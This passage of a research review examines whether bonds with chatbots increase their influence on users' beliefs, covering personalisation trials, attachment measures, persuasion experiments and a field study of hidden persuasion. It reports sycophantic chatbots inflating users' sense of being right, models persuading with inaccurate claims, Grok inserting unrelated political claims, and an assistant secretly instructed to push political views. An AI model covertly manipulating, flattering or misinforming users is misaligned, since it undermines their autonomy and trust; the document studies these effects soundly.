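The trials give little support to the idea that people grow fonder of a chatbot that remembers them. In the month-long trial, participants clearly noticed whether their chatbot had notes on earlier conversations, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 if it did and 33.0 if it did not. The notes moved people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend but had little effect on most outcomes. Warmth may have partly made up for the lack of notes, because among people whose chatbot had none, those with warm versions rated its memory 13.2 points higher.

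*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that focused mainly on personalisation. The 992 people analysed talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, covering topics such as setting boundaries or showing affection. One group's chatbot kept no information from earlier conversations. Another group's received summaries of them, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality.

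People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the week. Their ratings averaged 4.2 and rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Neither kind of personalisation made a detectable difference. All the groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure trust directly, but these ratings come close to it, and they rose along with closeness. They could have risen together because a bond makes people trust a source, or because people grow fond of a source that helps them.

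The paper attributes the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone in the analysis had five conversations, so there was no comparison group with fewer. The analysis also excluded the people who dropped out, about one in ten, who may have liked the chatbot least.

On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the group whose chatbot had no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored on that day and differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions, so the wording of those instructions may explain the result, as the researchers also acknowledge.

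The trial ended with a test of whether people would accept bad suggestions. The chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants who believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers had to decide which to accept. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that result came from an exploratory analysis and could be due to chance.

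After five days, participants were also more accepting of people who tell chatbots intimate things (up 0.74 points), seek friendship from them (0.47) or seek care from them (0.45). Approval of asking chatbots for advice rose by only 0.17 points. These beliefs about how people should treat AI, like the belief in AI consciousness, are closely related to the experience of using a chatbot. Personalisation did not strengthen them. Participants whose chatbot had a memory ended the week somewhat less approving of seeking advice or care from chatbots than those whose chatbot had none.

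According to Akbulut and colleagues, people who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, which is the result that matters most for their other beliefs. If that carried over into daily life, Ruth would consult her sister less often and hear fewer objections to the router theory. The group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine and so replaces people less easily. However, no group went without AI for the week, and the survey measured how comfortable people felt about seeking advice, not whether they sought it.

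### What users bring to a new chatbot

Most participants in these trials had little or no experience of AI companionship. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead began with 303 Americans who already used Replika or Character.AI. The researchers checked this by asking for chat records or a screenshot of the companion.

Their survey tested a sequence of four stages. A user first forms an idea of what the companion is, then feels that someone is present, then talks to it more and tells it more, and finally becomes attached or dependent. Each stage had several measures, which gave 840 possible paths through the sequence, and nearly all of them fitted the data.

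This result is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who is keen on their companion will probably give high answers to most questions about it. The survey also asked everything at one time, so it could not show which stage came first. Swapping the two middle stages made about half of the paths statistically insignificant, which gives some support to the proposed order. Three measures remained predictive after the researchers controlled for the others: whether users thought the companion could think and plan, whether being with it felt like being with a friend, and how actively they engaged with it.

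Hwang and colleagues then gave 110 of these users a plain chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to listen and respond. The users talked to it once a week for four weeks. Those who thought highly of their own companion tended to think highly of the plain chatbot too. From the third week, their views of it also moved closer to their views of their own companion.

People who already have a companion may be able to form a similar bond with almost any chatbot in a few weeks. But only 84 of the 110 participants were left by the fourth week, and those who saw no resemblance may have been more likely to drop out. There was also no comparison group of people without companions.

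If users do carry their bonds with them in this way, research on belief is harder to interpret. Suppose a survey found that people attached to a chatbot agreed with it more often than other users did. Attachment might not be the cause, because these people might warm to any chatbot and also believe what they read on a screen. The conversion studies had the same problem.

### Whether these bonds count as attachment

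John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who first described attachment, defined it in 1969 by four features, according to the summary in *AI in Psychotherapy*. Besides seeking someone out and feeling distress at separation, people feel safe in that person's presence and use them as a secure base from which to explore. A toddler uses her father as a secure base when she wanders off across a playground, looks back at him and then wanders further.

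The psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied this standard to research on robots and chatbots in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they concluded that people form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the 12 studies they examined do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. One of these studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from it. This shows that they valued its company, but not that it gave them the confidence to try new things.

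The objection is fair, and others have made it. In a 2025 review of 30 studies of emotional bonds with robots, Mitchell and Jeon criticized such work, according to Dolan, for rarely drawing on established theories of attachment. But a lack of proof doesn't show that the attachment is absent. Impram and colleagues did not set out to cover every study, and they had to reconstruct their selection after losing the records of their original search. They also included older robots and scripted chatbots, which can do far less than current models to make people feel safe.

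The markers that Kirk and colleagues used match Bowlby's four features unevenly:

| Feature of attachment | Nearest measure in the month-long trial | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking to be near | Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 points higher |
| Distress at separation | Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.04 points higher |
| Safety in its presence | Wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and using its advice | 2.71 points higher |
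| Secure base for exploring | None | Not measured |

Even the closest matches are only approximate. Wanting AI companionship in general is different from wanting to be near a particular chatbot, and feeling sorry that a pleasant conversation has ended is much milder than a child's distress when a parent leaves.

The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes another measure, a 15-item scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. It covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and believing that AI deserves moral consideration. Because the last part measures a belief about AI, a study that used the whole scale to predict whether people think AI is conscious would partly be using a belief to predict much the same belief.

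The editorial is mainly about whether a particular AI becomes irreplaceable to someone, even by an equally capable one. The evidence is mixed. Hwang and colleagues found that within weeks, people came to see a plain chatbot as similar to their own companions. But Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. They probably would not have grieved if any chatbot could take its place.

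The feelings a study measured matter more to the question of belief than what the study called them. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a 2026 review, separates trust in an AI from reliance, emotional attachment and harmful dependence. An emotional bond short of full attachment might be enough to make a chatbot's claims more convincing. Full attachment might matter more for whether a user would drop a belief to keep the chatbot, or keep the belief after everyone they know has objected.

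Trials like these can show what a few hours with a warmer chatbot do to ordinary volunteers. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes in total, and the five days of *Tailored to you* involved about an hour and a half. A devoted user could spend that long with a companion in a weekend. Researchers could run longer trials, but it would be hard to justify making people deeply attached to a chatbot for a year and then taking it away, so evidence about bonds that strong will have to come mostly from people who formed them on their own.

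## Short experiments on warmth and persuasion

Single-conversation experiments can't produce a deep attachment, but they can include far more people than a month-long trial. Many also measure beliefs about politics, health or morality, so they can test whether the arguments or people's feelings towards the source influence them more in the first few minutes. In most of these experiments, the arguments mattered more.

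### Facts and rapport

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in spring 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month later, more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Other researchers also found a sizeable effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), where one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income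 moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, the strategy closest to building rapport, has the persuader draw out the other person's views and listen to them before arguing. It moved opinion less than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible.

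Listening may have failed because it left less time for evidence. Conversations averaged only seven turns, and each turn spent asking about someone's views left fewer for presenting facts. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim, though the strength of this link is very uncertain because there were only eight strategies to compare. If the link is real, deep canvassing could have persuaded less because it contained fewer facts, and it might still help a persuader who presents the same facts with or without it.

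Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. Some models received a participant's initial rating and reasons for it, and others were also trained on details such as age and party. This weakens the argument that a companion will be persuasive because it knows its user. However, a short questionnaire reveals much less about someone than a year of confiding in a companion, and answering one doesn't make people feel known.

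The facts did not have to be true to persuade people. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants could not have checked that many claims in nine minutes and must have taken many of them on trust, so even this result depends partly on what people think of the source. They needed to believe that the chatbot knew its subject, which people can do without liking it.

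In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) had 1,297 people talk to GPT-4, which argued against a conspiracy theory they believed, in one of eight versions of the conversation. GPT-4 still reduced belief when participants knew that the aim was to change their minds, and when the researchers asked them to debate it. It did not reduce belief only in the version where it had to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

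In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), a pleasant conversation with a chatbot made people warmer towards the other party only when the chatbot played one of its members. In one study, American Democrats spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that played a typical Republican, debating cats and dogs with an equally polite chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. Afterwards the first group rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, compared with 17.0 for the pet debate and 17.1 for the game. In another study, people whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also warmed to it more. The change in beliefs may have caused the change in feelings, which is the reverse of an emotional bond changing a belief. Most of the added warmth faded within a week.

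### Taking the chatbot for a person

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's arguments are less persuasive when people are told that they come from an AI. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Some were told that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human-like tone made a detectable difference.

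Not everyone believed the label. In the "expert" group, 45% clearly showed in their writing that they thought they were talking to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues left out those who suspected an AI.

A later experiment found that the label did matter. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers told some participants that they would be talking to an AI, and others that they would be talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, they added delays and spelling mistakes. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points among people who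 thought they were talking to a human and by 7 among those who knew it was an AI. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would be less defensive with a machine.

Exclusions may explain part of this gap. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that they were talking to a human, which left 182. They could not exclude equivalent people from the AI group, because those participants were not deceived. If the 87 doubters had not changed their minds, including them would reduce the average fall in the human-label group from about 13 points to 9, and the gap from 6 points to less than 2. If the doubters had moved as much as the AI group did, the gap would still be about 4 points.

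The two experiments also differed in topic and date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and that distrust of AI had grown by the time of their study. Their participants judged the supposed human to be more neutral than the AI, and this judgement statistically accounted for much of the label's effect. Users of companion AI normally know they are talking to software. On this evidence, that knowledge might reduce a chatbot's influence by up to half, or not at all.

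### When people distrust the source

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also tried to make people suspicious of a chatbot. They studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before discussing the belief with ChatGPT, some participants read a warning that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop.

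This is good evidence that people's opinion of a source affects how much it persuades them, but weaker evidence about the effect of liking it. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. Although the photograph might be expected to provoke hostility, this warning reduced persuasion by 28%, only slightly more than the 23% for a milder warning about the training data. People may mainly have been responding to a relevant reason for doubt.

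The warning also changed the conversations. People who read the strongest version wrote more and argued more, so ChatGPT had to answer different objections. If an emotional bond had the opposite effect and made people argue less, researchers comparing beliefs afterwards still couldn't tell how much of the change came from people giving the same words more weight.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss one topic, such as climate change, with an AI model once a week for four weeks. Their convictions mostly held steady. Those who trusted AI more and had more agreeable personalities were more likely to report that the conversations had changed their opinions. But the researchers did not randomly assign trust, and agreeable people may be more willing to say that someone has influenced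 them.

### Friendly manners and personality

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct test of warmth. Participants were 407 UK adults, who decided whether to approve experts' recommendation that a fictional city set money aside for the risks of a planned flood-barrier project. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prepared arguments with everyone.

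Yazan and colleagues varied two features of the assistant. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The contextualised version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both features and some got neither. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

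The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone reduced its effect by about 7 points. Adding both reduced it by only 3.6 points, compared with the roughly 14 expected if the two losses had added up, and a difference of 3.6 points could easily be chance. Perhaps the features work better together because a reference to someone's hobby seems more natural from a chatty assistant than from a formal one.

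None of this carried over into decisions. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the money changed their minds, and trust in the assistant did not clearly differ either. The losses in confidence are also uncertain, because contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and contextualisation made answers easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of the two features were no longer statistically significant. The experiment gives no sign that a friendly manner makes an argument more persuasive, and the adjustment weakens its evidence that friendliness does harm.

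In *The Bots of Persuasion* by Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), 360 people spent three minutes with a chatbot that was collecting for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic outlook, an authoritative or submissive style, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then decided how much of a hypothetical €10 to give. Donations did not clearly differ across personalities. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones but tended to give them slightly more, though this difference was borderline statistically significant.

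Yet people who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. These two results are compatible if generous people tend to be trusting, or if people who have decided to give then think better of the chatbot that asked. Either explanation could also apply to attached users who agree with their companions.

Companion-like behaviour can also put people off. For *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations between simulated users and chatbots. Some of the chatbots claimed emotions, described a personal history or called the user "darling". In two studies, 628 Americans and then 3,646 people in four countries rated the chatbots. Both groups liked the companion-like chatbots slightly less than the ordinary ones and were slightly less willing to rely on them for information. Claiming a relationship with the user consistently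 lowered a chatbot's ratings.

But the raters in *CompanionSim* read conversations that were supposed to be someone else's. An endearment that sounds absurd to an outsider can be welcome to the person it is meant for. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbots themselves and found warm ones more engaging than cold ones. The *CompanionSim* ratings are better evidence of how companion-like chatbots come across to people who have no relationship with them, and most participants in short experiments have no such relationship either.

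### Closeness and liking

Some short exercises make people feel close to a stranger. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used one with 492 German students. In this exercise, two people take turns answering a series of questions for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers were written in advance, either by a real student or by an AI model that had invented a student's life. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each showing more overlap than the last.

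When participants believed their partner was human and the questions were personal, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human ones (4.48 compared with 3.85). The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. With small talk, the AI had no advantage. Telling people their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether the AI or a human had written the answers, but closeness still rose by about a point during the exercise.

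The paper's title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". This claim is stronger than the statistics support, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was inconclusive. A safer conclusion is that knowing about the AI reduces closeness but does not prevent it. Kleinert and colleagues did not measure whether closeness changed anyone's beliefs, and the prepared answers contained no attempt to persuade.

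A small experiment on moral judgements offers evidence about both liking and belief. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant discussed four of these situations with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a control chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. When the persuading chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the situations discussed with the control chatbot did not clearly change.

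Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and equally convincing, even though only one was trying to persuade them. This suggests that the persuasive chatbot's arguments changed the ratings, rather than any greater liking for it. But liking could still matter, because both chatbots may have been pleasant enough for people to listen to, and Teng and colleagues did not test a disliked chatbot that made the same arguments. With only 53 participants, they could also have missed a modest difference in liking.

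The size of the change may also be overstated. The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency after high ratings and strictness after low ones. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, even if nobody has argued with them. The control situations started near the middle, so they would show less of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as an explanation, but a comparison with equally extreme ratings that nobody challenged would be more convincing.

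### Agreement from a stranger

Sycophancy can change what users believe even when they have no emotional attachment to the AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people about conflicts in personal relationships. In one, participants considered a hypothetical conflict. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either tended to endorse their actions or did not. People who got the sycophantic responses rated their own behaviour as more right, by 2.04 points in the hypothetical case and 1.04 in the live conversation. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

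These are substantial effects on a belief that matters in people's lives. If Ruth quarrelled with her sister, a few minutes with such a chatbot, even one she had never used before, might make her less likely to apologise.

It is harder to tell whether agreement raised these ratings or a lack of agreement lowered them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which is mainly about people's satisfaction with human company, addresses this problem by defining sycophancy as active affirmation of a user's views and reasoning. It mainly compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. A study of belief could use the same three groups to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of being challenged.

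Agreement from a chatbot can also make people surer of opinions they already hold. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues reporting that sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme and increased overconfidence. The number-sequence experiment by Batista and Griffiths also found inflated confidence after about five minutes. These experiments did not include users who were fond of the chatbot, who may take its agreement more seriously than new users do.

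### What a few minutes leave out

Participants in these experiments had only just met the chatbot. Its warm style, such as a greeting and a few emojis, does not guarantee that users will become attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people enjoyed the warm chatbots most at the beginning, but sadness at parting grew over the weeks. A single conversation therefore takes place when the chatbot is most novel and users are least attached to it.

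The flood-barrier experiment hardly tested two of the ways a bond could change beliefs. Ruth trusted Len because she had watched him keep his word for months, but half of the participants finished the study in about 12 minutes. Participants also had nothing to lose by disagreeing with the assistant, because they had no reason to expect another conversation with it.

Most of the experiments also either produced closeness or tested arguments, but not both. Kleinert and colleagues made people feel closer to a partner but never had that partner argue for anything. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on hundreds of issues but did not try to make anyone fond of a model. To estimate relational persuasion, researchers would need to create closeness, test arguments on the same people, and give the same arguments to others who felt no closeness.

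Strong arguments may also make the effect of a bond harder to see. A chatbot that produces 25 claims in nine minutes can persuade a stranger, so affection has less room to increase the effect. Friends seldom argue like that. Len mostly told Ruth that routers ruin people's sleep, and she might have considered the idea because it came from him. The closest equivalent in these experiments is the conversation in which GPT-4 offered no counterevidence, which did not persuade participants, who had no history with the chatbot. The same weak case might be more persuasive to someone who had talked to the chatbot every day for a year.

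## A field experiment on persuasion by a familiar chatbot

In the summer of 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, researchers at Columbia and Yale, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views after they had used it for a month. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the experiment. The researchers wanted to know whether a company could quietly steer its users' opinions. A clumsy case had already occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

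### A month of ordinary use

The researchers emailed about five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to try a new AI assistant. It worked much like ChatGPT, with web search and voice conversations, and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

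Average trust in the assistant rose over the month from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Unhappy users skipping the weekly surveys could explain some of this small rise, but it fits Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, in which people came to think better of a chatbot simply by using it.

In August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant. A second group of 1,422 people got a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The third group kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.

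The hidden instruction allowed the assistant one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. If Ruth opposed UBI and asked for help with her household budget, the assistant might end its advice by saying that a guaranteed payment would make a bad month easier to get through.

Eight weeks of such remarks moved opinion by 0.034 SD towards the side the assistant argued for. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted support by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

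The smaller effect was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069 SD. Seven surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no clear sign that one was building up. If people were becoming more open to the assistant's views as they got used to it, the change was too small for these surveys to pick up.

### Why the effect was small

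Most participants hardly ever saw the argument. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all participants an economics story in their daily news and suggested financial topics to discuss. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. Arguments against UBI were particularly hard to work into a conversation, and the assistant often began them by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

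The average of 0.034 SD therefore includes many people whom the argument never reached. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had met a clear argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed opinions only through those arguments, the effect on the people it reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of 0.36. If rarity alone explained the gap, the average across the whole group would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, more than five times what the researchers found. Hedged mentions may also have persuaded some people, but then the true effect of the clear arguments would be even smaller than 0.07.

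The arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where UBI came up, the assistant wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants who encountered a clear argument did so in an average of 2.7 conversations, so they may have read about 150 words of persuasion in total over two months. They were usually trying to do something else at the time.

A remark like this also leaves little room for discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. That difference is too small to explain a fivefold gap by itself.

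Timing explains more of it. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some participants had met the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded over a month as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, to about 40% of its original size, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD. A comparison of people who had given the assistant an opening to discuss UBI within a day of the survey points the same way:

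| Estimate | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Everyone with the hidden instruction | 0.034 SD |
| People who met a clear argument | 0.07 SD |
| People who met a clear argument, among those with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 SD |

The third estimate is less reliable than the others, because people who talk about money or work the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. It is still well below 0.36, so fading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

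More frequent arguments did not make the assistant more persuasive either. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

An earlier pilot showed that hidden persuasion on this platform could work when people focused on the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and secretly instructed it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, too small to detect, after nine weeks.

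### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots can be very persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in ordinary use. Experiments that pay people to have them therefore probably overstate the risk to democracy. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more openly, which users and regulators would notice more easily.

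Records of ordinary use support the claim that political advice from chatbots is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analysed conversations from April and May, found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

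People also ignore most political messages they did not ask for. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every 1,000 people texted. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention.

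But the figures for Claude are percentages of conversations, not of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year, and at a rate of 0.51%, two or three of them would be about elections. The rate also changes with events. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

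People were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in little-known contests, such as elections for judges. A trusted source should matter most in these contests, because few voters already have an opinion about them. Even if political conversations are rare over the year, many of them may happen just when someone is making up their mind.

### Trust in the assistant

The result closest to relational persuasion comes from comparing participants by how much they had trusted the assistant before the hidden arguments began. The arguments moved opinion by 0.060 SD among those who trusted it and by 0.021 SD among the rest, an interaction effect of 0.039 SD.

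The difference was in the direction one would expect if trust makes a chatbot more persuasive, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If trust made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 38% of such experiments. Judging from that p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13 SD. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 SD or more, which is over three times the overall average effect, so it provides very little evidence either way.

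Even a clear difference would not have shown that a bond was responsible. The researchers did not randomly assign trust, and people who trusted the assistant may also have used it more or been readier to believe any source. The researchers also did not ask whether people were fond of the assistant, and people can trust a chatbot without being fond of it.

The tenfold gap between the hidden arguments and the open conversation doesn't show whether familiarity matters, because the two differed in length as well as in familiarity. The hidden arguments were brief remarks from a familiar assistant, while the open conversation was a long case made by a chatbot that participants had never used before. No participants received the same brief remarks from an unfamiliar chatbot.

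### What users noticed

Participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction sensed a difference without knowing about the instruction. They rated their assistant as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and more inclined to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) than people with the ordinary assistant rated theirs. They were also less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

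But their trust in the assistant did not clearly fall, and they sent it about as many messages as other participants did. They may have kept using it for the money, since everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues see users' annoyance as a commercial deterrent to secret persuasion, which is plausible where people can easily switch to another assistant.

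An attached user has more to lose by leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes a woman who decided to delete hers after finishing an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said their farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Someone in her position might notice a companion's bias and put up with it rather than leave.

### From an assistant to a companion

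Velez and colleagues studied a general assistant that people were paid to use, and the attachment it produced, if any, was probably weak. A companion might be more persuasive. Simon and Tadepalli regard competition for attention as the main obstacle, and a companion would not face it because its users come to it to talk. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI has had much persuasive effect in the world so far, but counts building relationships among the skills persuasion requires, and the hidden instruction made no use of that skill.

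A companion would also have more natural opportunities to raise some subjects. In the experiment, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. People who confide in a companion may talk every day about their partner, their health or their family, and a companion that claims to have feelings raises the question of AI consciousness just by doing so. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one woman's companion ended an essay with thanks to "my human partner". She asked what it meant, and their relationship became romantic. UBI had nothing to do with participants' relationship with their assistant, so the experiment can't show how easily a companion could influence beliefs connected to the user's relationship with it.

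The researchers could also have made the assistant more persuasive by training the model, as a company could, but they changed only its instructions. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a general warning before a conversation offers some protection. The consent form may have worked as a weak warning, although the open conversation still changed people's views substantially.

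In other respects, the experiment probably exaggerates what a company could achieve. The payments kept people talking, and the news story and suggested topics steered them towards economics. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it touches on everyday worries about work and money. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also picked models that followed the hidden instruction well in testing.

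A companion might also be less effective than an assistant at making this kind of argument, because people often want companions to take their side. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* turned to hers more often because she could count on it to agree with her. If it had started to dispute her politics, she might have talked to it less.

Velez and colleagues' assistant always argued against the user's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the user had none. Their experiment therefore tested whether people adopt a chatbot's opinion, but not whether they become surer of their own when it agrees with them. A companion that supported its user's existing view of UBI would not need to change the subject or hide its arguments, and the user would have less reason to find it biased.

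## Conversation records and users' own accounts

Researchers can study bonds with AI that formed outside experiments by reading saved conversations and asking users what happened. This evidence can show that someone's beliefs changed, and sometimes that the bond formed before the change. But accounts from volunteers can't show how often this happens, and neither source can show what the same person would have believed without the bond.

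### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest set of records comes from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant ones, such as routine technical work, and another rated the rest on several scales from none to severe.

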